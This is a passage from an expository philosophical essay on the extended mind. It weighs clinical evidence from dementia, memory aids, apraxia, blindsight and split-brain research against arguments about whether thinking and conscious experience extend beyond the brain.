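Otto is invented, but many real people with brain damage rely on notes, labels and familiar rooms. Supporters of the extended mind often cite some people with Alzheimer's disease in St. Louis, Missouri. Clark heard about them from Carolyn Baum, who headed occupational therapy at Washington University's medical school at the time. According to Drayson and Clark, these patients lived alone in the city even though they did so badly on standard tests that they should have been unable to live without help. Their homes had message centres with notes about what to do and when, labels and pictures on the doors, and names on family photographs. The patients recorded new events and plans in "memory books", and kept pots, pans and chequebooks in plain view.

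Clark thinks that the patients' homes, with their notes and labels, did some of the remembering. A supporter of the embedded view would say that the homes made up for the memory the patients had lost. Both assume that the notes and labels explain how the patients coped.

### Baum's patients

Clark is a philosopher reporting the observations of a clinician, Baum, who noticed these patients because they were coping. Other people with just as many labels in their homes may already have had to give up living alone.

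Edwards and Baum (1996), in *Functional performance of inner city African-American older persons with dementia*, assessed 60 people in their own homes. Those who lived alone managed daily life significantly better than those who lived with others, although both groups' thinking was about equally impaired. This fits Clark's account, but there is another simple explanation. People who stop coping alone tend to move in with relatives or go into care, so those who still live alone will be the more capable ones, whether or not they use labels. Edwards and Baum discussed how surroundings might support people, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of notes or labels.

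The people who lived alone may also have had more help than "alone" suggests. Edwards and Morris (2007), in *Alone and confused*, studied 343 older African Americans with dementia. The 179 who lived alone had more carers than the others and relied more often on neighbours and friends. Daily visits from a neighbour may help someone more than labels on cupboards.

Many such people were not coping well. Edwards and Morris found that a significant proportion of the people they studied had inadequate care. *Home-based multidisciplinary diagnosis and treatment of inner-city elders with dementia* (Edwards, Baum and colleagues, 1999) describes a St. Louis programme whose clients had numerous medical and social problems that nobody was managing. Outsiders can easily miss such difficulties. Kathleen Healy, a 60-year-old with memory loss who lives alone in California, told KFF Health News for *Going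 It Alone* that even when her house is a mess or she is losing track of her bills, she can pull herself together and walk out of the door, and "nobody knows what's going on".

Clark's patients did better at home than their test scores predicted, but tests can also make people look more capable than they are at home. In Edwards and Baum's *Performance Based Assessment of Inner City Elders with Dementia*, an occupational therapist watched 52 people cook, pay bills, manage medicines and make a telephone call in their own homes, and recorded how much prompting they needed. Paying bills was the hardest task. Even people with very mild dementia had trouble putting steps in order, a problem that brief memory tests don't detect.

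Labels and open shelves may well help people with dementia. But the evidence from St. Louis doesn't show how much they help, and it can't show whether they are part of anyone's memory.

### Brushing teeth with and without a toothbrush

*Towards externalist psychopathology* (Sneddon, 2002) defends the idea that some disorders of thinking involve more than the brain, using apraxia as an example. Doctors often test for apraxia by asking a patient to mime an action such as brushing their teeth. Many patients who fail the test have no trouble brushing their teeth at home with a real toothbrush. The patient's brain is the same in both places, so the damage can't fully explain the failure. Sneddon suggests that such apraxias may be "problems of brain-world coordination".

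Comparing miming with actual brushing is useful because it changes the surroundings and leaves the brain alone, whereas a lesion study does the reverse. However, miming is a different task from brushing, because the patient has to imagine the brush and produce every movement without it. Failing to mime may therefore show only that the patient can't mime. Drayson and Clark accept that a person can lose one ability and keep the other.

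A rival explanation is that the toothbrush supplies cues to a damaged brain system. The handle limits how a person can hold it, the bristles press back against the teeth, and the routine always starts at the bathroom sink. The brain may still store the skill but need these prompts to retrieve it, just as someone may not remember a song until they hear the first line. FP, the businessman who mimed using scissors as if they were tweezers, did much better with real tools in his hand.

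Goldenberg, Hentze and Hermsdörfer (2004) tested one possible cue by giving patients a plain bar to hold while they mimed. The bar didn't help on average, so holding something is apparently not enough. The shape of the real tool, or its effect on other objects, seems to matter more.

Having the real objects at hand doesn't always prevent mistakes either. Foundas and colleagues (1995) watched people who had apraxia after a left-hemisphere stroke eat a meal. The patients made more mistakes with cutlery than healthy people did.

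Sneddon is right that a patient's performance in a clinic can be a misleading guide to what they can do. But both explanations predict that patients will do better with a toothbrush, so the improvement is not evidence that the brush is part of knowing how to brush.

### Trials of memory aids

NeuroPage was a paging service for people with memory and planning problems. A computer sent each person messages such as "take your tablets" at times they had arranged. Barbara Wilson, the psychologist who worked with JC, and her colleagues tested it in *Reducing everyday memory and planning problems by means of a paging system* (2001). The 143 participants were between 8 and 83 years old, and most had had a head injury or a stroke. Each chose some everyday tasks, and for two weeks they or their carers recorded which ones they completed. Half the participants, chosen at random, then had a pager for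 seven weeks while the others waited, and then the groups swapped.

People completed about half of their tasks before they had a pager and about three-quarters with one. More than 80% of those who finished the trial did significantly better with the pager than before. People on the waiting list didn't improve until they got a pager, so the passage of time can't explain the gain. The record-keepers knew who had a pager, which may have exaggerated the effect, but generous record-keeping alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

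Most of the improvement lasted for at least seven weeks after people returned the pager, perhaps because the messages had helped them form habits. If the pager had been doing a fixed share of the remembering, their performance should have fallen as soon as it was gone. Fish and colleagues (2008) later found that people with head injuries had kept their gains, while people with strokes had returned to their starting level. The same device can apparently train some people and compensate for a lost ability in others.

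Wearable cameras also seem to do more than store information. The SenseCam hangs around the neck and takes pictures automatically through the day. Berry and colleagues (2007) tested it with Mrs B, who had severe memory loss after an inflammation of the brain. She reviewed pictures of some events and read a written diary of others. She could recall about 80% of recent events after reviewing the pictures, compared with about 49% after reading the diary. She still remembered the photographed events after three months without looking at the pictures, but remembered nothing of the diary events after a month without reading about them. The study had only one patient, and a few hundred photographs contain much more detail than a diary entry. But if the result is right, looking at the pictures strengthened memories in her brain, whereas Otto's notebook stores information for him to look up.

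*Preserving Narrative Identity for Dementia Patients* (Heersmink, 2022) describes a similar effect with "life story books" of photographs, letters and tickets. Mary, an 80-year-old with moderate dementia, made one from her wedding album and old telegrams. Her sister was astonished at how much Mary then remembered about her husband, who had died early in their marriage. Heersmink argues that objects like these sometimes supply information that the brain has lost, so that the memory is partly in the object. That may be true in some cases, but it can't explain how Mary told stories that weren't in the album.

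Evidence about phones is less clear. Scullin and colleagues (*Using smartphone technology to improve prospective memory functioning*, 2022) taught 52 older people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia to use either a reminder app or a voice recorder for four weeks. Both groups reported forgetting fewer of the things they had meant to do. But every participant got one of the two tools, so some of the change may have come from the attention they received or from hoping to improve. A 2017 Cochrane review found no trials of electronic memory aids for people with dementia that met its standards.

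### Technology use and cognitive decline

*A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of technology use in general, covering more than 411,000 adults with an average age of about 69. Those who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment (an odds ratio of 0.42), which news reports wrongly described as a 58% lower risk. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If 20% of non-users are impaired, their odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 0.42 gives users odds of 0.105, which means that about 9.5% of them are impaired. In this example, users' risk is still 52% lower.

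The cause of the difference is hard to know. Wealthier, healthier and better-educated people use more technology. The association remained when researchers adjusted for such factors, but adjustments are never complete. People in the early stages of dementia may also stop using a phone because it has become confusing, years before they are diagnosed. The longitudinal studies followed people for about six years on average, and Alzheimer's disease can develop unnoticed for much longer.

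Even if technology protects people, these figures are poor evidence for the extended mind. Most of the technology was not a memory aid, and people usually take cognitive tests without their phones. Better scores would suggest that using technology had kept their brains in better condition. Diagnoses are a partial exception, because they depend on how well someone manages daily life. A person whose phone reminds them to pay bills may avoid a diagnosis they would otherwise have received.

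### Moving people with dementia

If a familiar home does part of a person's thinking, moving them out should impair their thinking at once. In *Overcoming Deadlock*, Vold (2018) compares moving people with Alzheimer's away from their notes and labels to giving them new brain damage. Vold adds that the embedded view struggles to explain why they so often get worse after a move, but this seems mistaken, because that view also predicts that people will do worse when they lose surroundings that support their thinking.

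People with dementia often get worse after a move. Ryman and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found that most moves harmed people's health, most commonly by increasing stress. But people usually move because they are already getting worse, and moving changes their sleep, food, company and medicines as well as their labels.

In *Nursing Home Placement, Day Care Use, and Cognitive Decline in Alzheimer's Disease* (2007), the neuropsychologist Robert Wilson and colleagues followed 432 people who were living in the community at the start, testing them every six months for up to four years. During that time, 155 moved into nursing homes. Those who moved had lower scores and then declined faster. But among people who had often gone to day care beforehand, moving was not associated with faster decline. Perhaps day care had got them used to unfamiliar places and people.

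The tests in that study didn't let people use their kitchens or notebooks. Those aids weren't contributing to the scores before the move, so losing them can't by itself explain the faster decline. If Vold is right, people should suddenly get worse at everyday tasks after a move, while their unaided test scores stay about the same. Much of that drop should disappear if someone puts the old labels and furniture back.

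Heersmink recommends that people who have to move should rebuild as much of their old surroundings as they can. Researchers could study this by randomly giving some new residents a room laid out like the one they left. If those residents were better than the others at finding their clothes and remembering appointments from the first day, that would suggest that familiar things help with these tasks. Lower stress would be a less likely explanation if the advantage appeared only in tasks that involved those things. Even then, people might need the things without the things being part of their minds.

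### How far real patients resemble Otto

Otto's notebook helps him because he has the skills to use it. He recognises that information will be useful and writes it down where he can find it. Later he has to realise he needs it, remember that he has a notebook, find the page and understand it. Clark and Chalmers's four features mostly describe how the notebook serves him and barely cover these skills, which dementia erodes.

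According to Heersmink, people with Alzheimer's first lose the ability to form new memories. In the middle stage of dementia they need help with washing and dressing, and by the late stage they depend completely on others. Many use memory books in the early and middle stages. Otto is therefore most realistic if his disease is mild, but people with mild Alzheimer's usually still remember a good deal without aids.

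Giving someone a notebook is not enough to make them rely on it as Otto does. In *The memory support system for mild cognitive impairment*, Greenaway and colleagues (2013) gave a combined calendar and notebook to 40 people whose memory was worse than normal for their age but who didn't have dementia. They also trained half of them, chosen at random, to use it. The trained group used it much more reliably and managed daily life better, and they were still ahead eight weeks after the training ended. Both groups had the same notebook, so the difference came from what the trained people had learned.

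Bomilcar, Bertrand and colleagues (2021), in *The Seven Selves of Dementia*, note that people with dementia often don't realise that they have problems. Someone who thinks their memory is fine has little reason to consult a notebook. Yet some people adapt without acknowledging any difficulty, for example by avoiding driving in unfamiliar places or relying on a passenger for directions. In one experiment, people with Alzheimer's sensibly spent less time studying material they had already seen, although they couldn't accurately predict how well they would remember it. A person may therefore be able to use an aid well without fully recognising their difficulties, especially if using it has become a habit.

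The aids that require the least effort from patients are also the least like Otto's notebook. A pager alerts its owner, who doesn't have to remember to check it, but it provides only the reminders that someone set up beforehand. A label on a cupboard helps only a person who is standing in front of it. Otto consciously accepted the entries in his notebook, but a man whose daughter labelled his cupboards may never have consciously accepted the information on the labels.

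JC resembles Otto much more closely than most people with Alzheimer's do. Because his brain was damaged only around the hippocampus, he could still plan and build up his own aids. People like him are the best evidence that someone can live much as Otto does, but JC's success also depended heavily on the rest of his brain.

### Restoration and compensation

Therapists distinguish restorative rehabilitation, which tries to repair a lost ability, from compensatory rehabilitation, which helps the person live with the impairment. Practising remembering longer and longer lists is restorative, while using a diary is compensatory. Many people regard compensation as second best. Drayson and Clark argue that if thinking takes place partly outside the brain, some of what therapists call compensation is really restoration.

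One thought experiment involves a Scrabble player who can no longer make long words after a stroke. The stroke may have damaged her knowledge of words, or it may have left her hands too clumsy to shuffle the tiles on her rack, which is how she used to find long words. We could test this by having someone else rearrange the tiles whenever she asked. If she could then make long words again, her vocabulary had survived and she had lost only a way of searching it. Letting her shuffle tiles on a screen would restore her old method.

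The St. Louis patients, by contrast, presumably found the bathroom without a sign on the door before they fell ill. The sign replaces part of their old arrangement rather than restoring it. Drayson and Clark could say that the means don't matter as long as the patients get the ability back. We should then ask how much of the ability has returned. The table shows three possible results when an aid improves someone's performance.

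| What happens | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The improvement lasts after the aid is gone | The brain has recovered, or the person has learned a new habit |
| The improvement depends on the aid, which helps only with tasks someone prepared for | The aid compensates for an ability that is still missing |
| The improvement depends on the aid, but with it the person can do nearly everything the old ability allowed | The person and the aid together have the ability again |

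The photographs that helped Mrs B seem to fit the first row, as does the pager for many people with head injuries. For people who had had strokes, the pager fits the second row. It could remind them to take a tablet at nine, but it couldn't help them tell a doctor when their headaches had started.

A result in the third row would be the most favourable to Drayson and Clark. Researchers could look for it by asking people like JC unexpected questions that their aids weren't set up to answer, such as whether two people they had met that month knew each other. If people like JC could combine and correct their records about as flexibly as other people combine and correct memories, it would be reasonable to call their memory restored. A supporter of the embedded view could still call this excellent compensation, but would have trouble naming anything the person had not regained, except the ability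 to remember unaided.

Vold objects to the embedded view that, if only neurons can do mental work, even Diva's silicon circuit, which restores her ability to divide, merely compensates for her injury. This is a fair objection to anyone who accepts that premise, but many critics of the extended mind already accept that the circuit is part of her thinking.

### Whether taking an aid away injures a person

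Drayson and Clark ask whether someone who steals Otto's notebook has only robbed him, or has also damaged him as a person. Daniel Dennett, whom Heersmink quotes, wrote that taking people with dementia out of their homes could be "just as devastating a development as undergoing brain surgery". Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, consider a thief who tears out the page with the museum's address just after Otto has said he wants to go there. They conclude that if the extended mind is real, which they don't argue, tearing out the page could violate the same right as tampering with Inga's brain to disturb her memory.

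Some philosophers also argue in reverse, using the moral judgement to support the extended mind. Vold says that we would protect people's aids better if we regarded the aids as parts of their minds, and counts this as one reason to accept that view.

The philosopher Neil Levy had already seen the difficulty with this, although he accepts the extended mind. He distinguished a strong principle, that altering the things a person thinks with is as serious as altering their brain, other things being equal, because the mind extends into those things, from a weaker one, that it is as serious whenever our reasons for objecting to the brain alteration also apply to the outside things. Supporters of the embedded view can accept the weak principle, because if Otto can't find his way home without his notebook, he is equally lost whether it was part of his mind or something his mind needed.

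Other cases support Levy's point. Stealing a diabetic's insulin is serious because it may kill them, whether or not the vial counts as part of their body. Losing part of the mind, meanwhile, can be trivial. If someone erased Inga's memory of the price of a sandwich she bought years ago, she would lose part of her mind but hardly be worse off. How serious the harm is depends mostly on what the person can no longer do or enjoy, and on how easily they can replace what they have lost.

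Drayson and Clark reply that people are less likely to protect something they think of as a mere support. This may be true, but it is a claim about how people behave, and at most it gives us a reason to talk as if notebooks were parts of minds. We could instead tell nurses and judges how much harm taking the notebooks away does.

King (2016), in *Learning Disability and the Extended Mind*, makes a different moral argument, which Vold adopts. King imagines Dana, who has a learning disability and can't compare complicated options in her head but decides as well as anyone when she can draw a diagram of them. According to King, the embedded view implies that Dana does less of the thinking than someone who needs no diagram, and so deserves less credit. King argues that we should reject this conclusion because it marginalises people like Dana. Just as a runner who goes farther in good shoes has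 become a better runner, Dana is better at deciding when she has her diagram. King offers this as a reason to adopt the extended view as a way of evaluating people, and takes no position on where the mind really is.

Cassinadri and Fasoli (2023), in *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*, reply that the argument gets its moral force from the extra assumption that a person who relies on a tool outside their mind is worth less or deserves less respect. They call this assumption ableist. Without it, the embedded view is no longer insulting to Dana, because everyone depends on other people and on tools. They also point out that using a tool well takes skill. Dana has to decide what to put in her diagram and how to read it, and she can take credit for that on either view.

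This reply seems right. King's comparison with running shoes supports it, since we praise the runner without thinking the shoes are part of her legs. Vold also mentions that students with learning disabilities feel more capable and independent with such technology. That is a good reason to provide it, but people would presumably feel the same about a tool that helped them think without being part of their minds.

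Where the mind is located might still affect what kind of wrong someone has committed. A person who secretly reads Otto's notebook invades his privacy whether or not it is part of his mind. If it is, they have also read his mind, and a court that could never order a search of Inga's memories might then have to treat his notebook the same way. But a legislature could specially protect such notebooks because of what they contain and how much their owners depend on them. It can already protect letters to a lawyer without deciding that they are part of anyone's mind.

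## Whether conscious experience extends beyond the brain

Some philosophers believe that a thief who takes Otto's notebook takes some of his beliefs, but very few believe that the thief takes any of his experiences. While the notebook is shut, Otto isn't experiencing anything in it. The case is less clear when he opens it and sees the address. On the brain-bound view, the page causes an experience that takes place in his brain. Defenders of **extended consciousness** think the physical processes that make up the experience can include his eye movements, or even the page.

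The dispute is about where the processes that produce experiences are, not where the experiences seem to be. As Clark (2009) points out in *Spreading the Joy*, a toothache feels as if it is in the tooth, but the processes that produce the pain may be somewhere else.

### Why Clark and Chalmers stop at beliefs

Clark and Chalmers allowed that experience might stay in the head, and both later looked for a reason why it should differ from belief. Clark's reason is speed. On some theories, a conscious experience requires distant groups of nerve cells to fire in step to within a thousandth of a second. The body passes on slower changes but not ones this fast, much as a wall lets through the bass of a neighbour's music but muffles the treble. The world could then drive the brain's activity without taking part in the exchanges that make up the experience. Otto's notebook doesn't have to be that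 fast to store a belief.

Clark's argument is no stronger than those theories. Chalmers had similarly suggested that our conscious connection to the world carries too little information for consciousness to extend beyond the brain. Karina Vold objected that the eyes take in an enormous amount of information very quickly. Chalmers now accepts her objection and has a different explanation.

Chalmers starts from Diva's silicon circuit, which even Adams, Aizawa and Rupert accept could be part of someone's thinking. He writes that if this were enough to establish the extended mind, it would be like "declaring victory in Vietnam and going home". He therefore reserves the term "extended mind" for cases where things become part of a mind through perception and action.

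| | Diva's circuit | Otto's notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the brain | Direct, by wire or radio | Through his eyes and hands |
| Could it be part of someone's thinking or beliefs? | Yes, as many critics agree | Yes, if the extended mind is real |
| Could a thing connected in this way be part of an experience? | Yes, in principle | No, according to Chalmers |

Chalmers thinks information can be part of an experience only if it is directly available for controlling speech and action. Information on a page of Otto's notebook has to travel to his eye, then to his visual cortex, and then to the areas that control what he does. The brain activity behind an experience is already partway between the visual cortex and those areas. A stored belief only has to be able to enter consciousness, from where it can guide action, and reading can bring it there.

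"Direct" is a matter of degree, since signals inside the brain also pass through several areas. Someone who thinks seeing consists in exploring the world will also deny that experience needs this sort of directness. Chalmers doesn't regard his argument as a proof. It explains why experience would stop at the senses if we already have reason to think it does.

### The Tetris player's experience

Farkas (2019) argues in *Extended mental features* that Clark and Chalmers can't easily accept extended thinking while rejecting extended experience. In their example, a Tetris player watches a shape turn on the screen, which is a conscious experience. If the player's mental process is spread over the player and the computer, a conscious process seems to be spread over them too.

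Supporters of the extended mind could reply that only the job of finding out whether the shape fits extends beyond the brain, and that a machine could do this job without experiencing anything. Farkas answers that the player's experience does the job by showing where the shape is, so it is hard to separate the experience from the job. She also uses one of Clark's own tests against him. Suppose an exact copy of the player's brain came into existence by chance, with no screen in front of it. If the copy would have the same experience, the screen isn't part of that experience. The copy would presumably hallucinate the screen, and could judge from the hallucination whether the shape fitted. Farkas concludes that the screen is only a cause in the player's case, and that supporters of the extended mind should rely on Otto instead.

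Clark and Chalmers could reply that the turning is part of the player's thinking but that seeing the result happens in the head. The copy can judge the shape only in the position it hallucinates. Something else has to work out how the shape would look after another turn, and for the real player the computer does this. The reply is consistent, but it makes the computer's contribution look more like a pocket calculator's, which few people count as part of anyone's thinking.

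### A brain that predicts its input

According to an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses and tries to reduce the difference between prediction and signal, called the **prediction error**. Someone who reaches for a mug and feels nothing can reduce the error by changing their mind about where the mug is or by moving their hand until they feel it. The brain gives more weight to errors in signals it expects to be reliable.

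In *The self-evidencing brain*, Hohwy assumes that this theory is true and argues that it implies the mind ends at the sense organs. The brain can compare its predictions only with the signals that reach it, so it has to infer everything beyond them. To use a phone, for example, it needs a model of where the phone is and how it will respond to a touch. Hohwy therefore thinks the phone is part of the world the mind represents, not part of the mind. He thinks the same is true of most of the body, and that Otto's notebook is special only because Otto's brain expects the signals from it to be unusually reliable.

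Hohwy accepts that a brain and other equipment could in principle form a system that reduces prediction error. He doubts that a notebook belongs to such a system, because it doesn't exchange predictions and errors with the brain as brain areas do with each other. Including the notebook would also create two overlapping agents, Otto and Otto-with-notebook, where we would expect one.

The mathematical name for this kind of boundary is a **Markov blanket**. It is a set of states *b* that separates what is inside, *i*, from what is outside, *o*, so that

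p(*i*, *o* | *b*) = p(*i* | *b*) × p(*o* | *b*)

Anyone who knows the state of the boundary learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside. If a heating controller responds only to a thermometer, someone who knows the thermometer's reading can't predict what the controller will do any better by checking the weather.

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, in *Extended Consciousness and Predictive Processing*, accept the theory but deny that the boundary has to be at the senses. In *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, on The Brains Blog, they note that cells, organs and whole animals all have such boundaries. They draw a single boundary around a spider and its web, because the spider maintains the web and uses it to catch food. They also include Otto's notebook within his boundary, because he maintains it and his expectations would keep turning out wrong without it.

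They are right that the equation doesn't pick out one boundary as the edge of the mind. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that when philosophers draw surprising conclusions from Markov blankets, those conclusions depend mostly on extra premises. This seems true of both sides. Hohwy has to assume that whatever the brain has to model is outside the mind, although on his own theory brain areas also predict one another's activity. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein have to assume that whatever helps a person keep errors low in the long run is inside the mind.

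### Culture shock and the taste of wine

An argument about the boundary of the mind doesn't by itself show anything about conscious experience. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein address experience through the example of culture shock in *Diachronic Constitution and Extended Consciousness*, on The Brains Blog. Eva Hoffman moved from Poland to Vancouver at 13. After three nights, she woke from a dream feeling, "I don't see what I've seen, don't comprehend what's in front of me". Kirchhoff and Kiverstein imagine two Evas with the same expectations, one in Vancouver and one back in Poland. Only the Eva in Vancouver has culture shock, and they think the surrounding culture explains the difference.

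But the two Evas see and hear different things, so their brains are doing different things even if their expectations match. A supporter of the brain-bound view can say that the difference in experience consists in this difference in brain activity, which the culture causes. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein reply that this separates causes from constituents too sharply. They argue that an experience unfolds over time, and that the practices that keep shaping it can be part of it. They would still have to explain which of the many things that shape an experience are part of it.

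The philosophers Susan Hurley and Alva Noë offer a better argument. Perhaps the only natural way to experience the exact taste of a certain wine is to roll it across the tongue, because nothing else could take the brain through the right sequence of states. Clark considers this the most promising argument for extended consciousness, but he replies that the wine may still only cause the brain's activity. Similarly, a television picture depends from moment to moment on the signal, but the transmitter isn't part of what produces the picture inside the set. Facchin and Negro, in *Predictive processing and extended consciousness*, add that the argument would make far too much of the world part of experience, just as critics say the argument about Otto would make whole libraries part of a person's beliefs. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2023), in *Commentary on “Predictive Processing and Extended Consciousness”*,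 maintain that none of these objections succeeds.

### Damage to the brain, the eyes and the limbs

A very small lesion can end all experience. Fischer and colleagues (2016) compared 12 people whose brainstem lesions had put them in a coma with 24 whose lesions had not. Ten of the 12 had damage in one small area towards the back of the upper brainstem, compared with only one of the 24. In locked-in syndrome the damage is further forward, and people stay aware.

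Unlike people in a coma, people in a vegetative state open their eyes and have periods of sleep and waking, but they show no sign of awareness. The vegetative state usually follows widespread damage to the cortex, the thalamus or the fibres between them. Some of these people may be aware but unable to show it. Bodien and colleagues (2024) asked 241 people who didn't respond to commands to carry out mental tasks, such as imagining a movement, and recorded their brain activity. In about a quarter of them, the activity changed as it would in someone following the instructions.

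Other lesions remove only one kind of experience. After damage to a visual area that handles motion, a person may see the world as a series of still pictures, even though their eyes work.

In **blindsight**, people with damage to the main visual area of the cortex respond to things they say they can't see. Weiskrantz and colleagues (1974) tested DB, who was blind in the left half of his visual field after surgeons removed part of his right visual cortex. When they asked him to guess, he pointed fairly accurately to lights on that side and could usually tell a cross from a circle. He was surprised to learn how well he had done. Another man, TN, lost the main visual area on both sides to strokes but could walk down a cluttered corridor without bumping into anything.

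TN's eyes could still guide his legs, yet he reported seeing nothing. This suggests that a working loop between the eyes, the body and the world isn't enough for ordinary visual experience. Some critics think blindsight is very faint conscious vision that patients hesitate to call seeing, and DB did sometimes feel that something was there. Even so, DB had lost most of his visual experience but could still use his eyes to guide many of his actions.

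Experiences of seeing or of having a limb can continue after the eyes or limb are damaged or lost. Adults who go blind usually still see things in their dreams, and most people who lose a limb still feel it. That feeling doesn't require the limb, though it may partly depend on the remaining nerves, since an anaesthetic injected near the spine relieves phantom pain in some amputees. People blind from birth generally report no pictures in their dreams, so the brain may need earlier input from the eyes to produce visual experiences without them.

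Clark warns against concluding too much from dreams. Dreaming of a wine without drinking it doesn't show that tasting a real one happens entirely in the brain, just as having some experiences without using the brain's hearing areas doesn't show that hearing can happen without them. He is equally critical of the argument that experience happens entirely in the brain because a brain in a vat could have all our experiences if scientists fed it the right signals. A sophisticated enough vat could also replace a missing brain area that processes motion, but we wouldn't conclude that this area plays no part in normal sight.

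These warnings are fair, but the evidence still favours the view that conscious experience doesn't extend beyond the brain. Lesions in some visual areas can stop people from dreaming in pictures, while the loss of both eyes usually doesn't. Defenders of extended consciousness can say that waking sight includes the eyes and the world and dreaming doesn't, but they then have to explain how processes with such different parts can produce such similar experiences.

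### Split-brain patients

Surgeons sometimes control severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that connects the two hemispheres. Each hemisphere processes the opposite half of the visual field and mostly controls the opposite hand, and the left one usually controls speech. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe who saw the word "Texas" in the left half of his visual field. His left hand drew a cowboy hat, but he couldn't explain why. Results like this led researchers to propose that each hemisphere had a mind of its own. In daily life, however, these patients behave much like anyone else and say they feel unchanged.

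Pinto and colleagues (2017) argued that split-brain surgery divides perception but not consciousness. Wherever something appeared in the visual field, their patients could report its presence and location with either hand or in speech. One patient was better at matching pictures on the left and at naming them on the right, but his accuracy did not depend on how he answered. If a separate mind controlled each hand, we would expect his accuracy to depend on which hand he used.

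*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on four more patients. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three of them, and all but about a centimetre at the back in the fourth, BT. In one test the researchers touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the place on the same hand or the matching place on the other.

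| Correct answers | Same hand | Other hand |
|---|---|---|
| BT (about 1 cm left) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR (complete cut) | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ (complete cut) | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ (complete cut) | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

Patients would have got 20% or 25% right by guessing, depending on how they answered. TJ said she felt nothing when she held an object in her left hand, although she could use that hand to show where someone had touched it. BT passed every test, although the researchers had expected him to fail the tests of touch because his remaining fibres normally connect visual areas. He had had about six years to adapt, whereas a similar patient tested within months of surgery had some difficulties.

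Bekir and colleagues think their results count against Pinto's. The touch results do, since TJ couldn't answer with the other hand. The visual results are easier to reconcile with Pinto's, because Bekir's patients had to say how many fingers the examiner was holding up, while Pinto's patients did best at reporting whether and where something appeared. With so few patients and trials, some of the disagreement may come from differences between patients.

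None of these tests directly measures how many minds a patient has. De Haan and colleagues, who include Pinto and one of his critics, agree that the question is open. They suggest asking a patient to choose one of four options and indicate the choice by imagining something, while a scanner measures activity in each hemisphere separately. Two independent minds choosing at random would agree about 25% of the time.

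### Messages that leave the skull

Some of the unity in split-brain patients may come from signals that pass outside the brain. One hemisphere can move the eyes or tense a muscle in the face, and the other can notice the movement and work out what the first one saw. Researchers call this cross-cueing. The movements can be too small for an observer to see.

Joe once did something similar openly. Donald and Valerie MacKay showed a digit to his right hemisphere, and he tried to guess it aloud. After each wrong guess, his left hand pointed up if the digit was higher or down if it was lower, until he said the right one. Each answer can rule out about half of the remaining digits, so four well-chosen guesses are enough. De Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the digit all along and only had trouble saying it. But if his left hemisphere really didn't know, it got the answer through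 the loop between his voice and hand.

A supporter of extended cognition could reasonably say that the two hemispheres, the voice and the hand worked out the answer as one system, like Hutchins's navigators. But it is much less plausible that the loop joined two experiences into one. "Higher" and "lower" are enough to identify a 7, but they don't convey what colour it was or how it looked on the screen. The left hemisphere would have learned what the right one saw without seeing it, as someone can learn the score of a match over the telephone. On Chalmers's account, too, the loop can't be part of an experience, because it runs through perception and action.

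BT's remaining fibres also only carry signals, so why should they join two minds if hand movements don't? The fibres are faster, and they let each hemisphere affect the other without either having to perceive and interpret a movement. If Clark is right about timing, that could be the important difference. But BT's scores show only that information passes easily between his hemispheres, not whether he has one experience or whether Joe had two.

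A later study of one patient, DDC, shows how hard this is to judge. *Visual integration across fixation* reports that he was very bad at matching shapes on opposite sides of his visual field but was confident he was doing well. He could combine information from the two sides when the task forced him to work slowly, one step at a time. The researchers think he used a slow, conscious route inside the brain, but cross-cueing might also work better when a patient has more time.

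### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

The clearest test of whether experience needs a body would use a piece of living brain with no connection to one. Hemispherotomy, an operation for epilepsy, comes close to creating these conditions. It disconnects most of a hemisphere but leaves it in the skull with its blood supply. If the disconnected hemisphere had experiences, it would have them without sensory input and could not control any muscles to report them.

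For *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex of awake humans* (2025), Colombo and colleagues recorded cortical electrical activity in ten children before and after surgery. While the children were awake, the isolated cortex produced large, slow waves like those of deep sleep or anaesthesia, and still did so months or years after the operation. The connected hemisphere didn't change in this way.

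This suggests that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness, but slow waves are an imperfect guide. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, have very large slow waves while awake and responding to people. People woken from slow-wave sleep also sometimes report dreams. In addition, the disconnected hemispheres were diseased before the operation, although comparing recordings from before and after it helps to separate the effects of the disease from those of the surgery.

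If the isolated cortex were aware, that would be very strong evidence that experience can continue without a body or a world. A lack of awareness wouldn't support extended consciousness, because the surgery cuts the cortex off from the brainstem and thalamus as well as from the senses. Damage to the brainstem or thalamus can abolish awareness even when the eyes, the limbs and the outside world remain.
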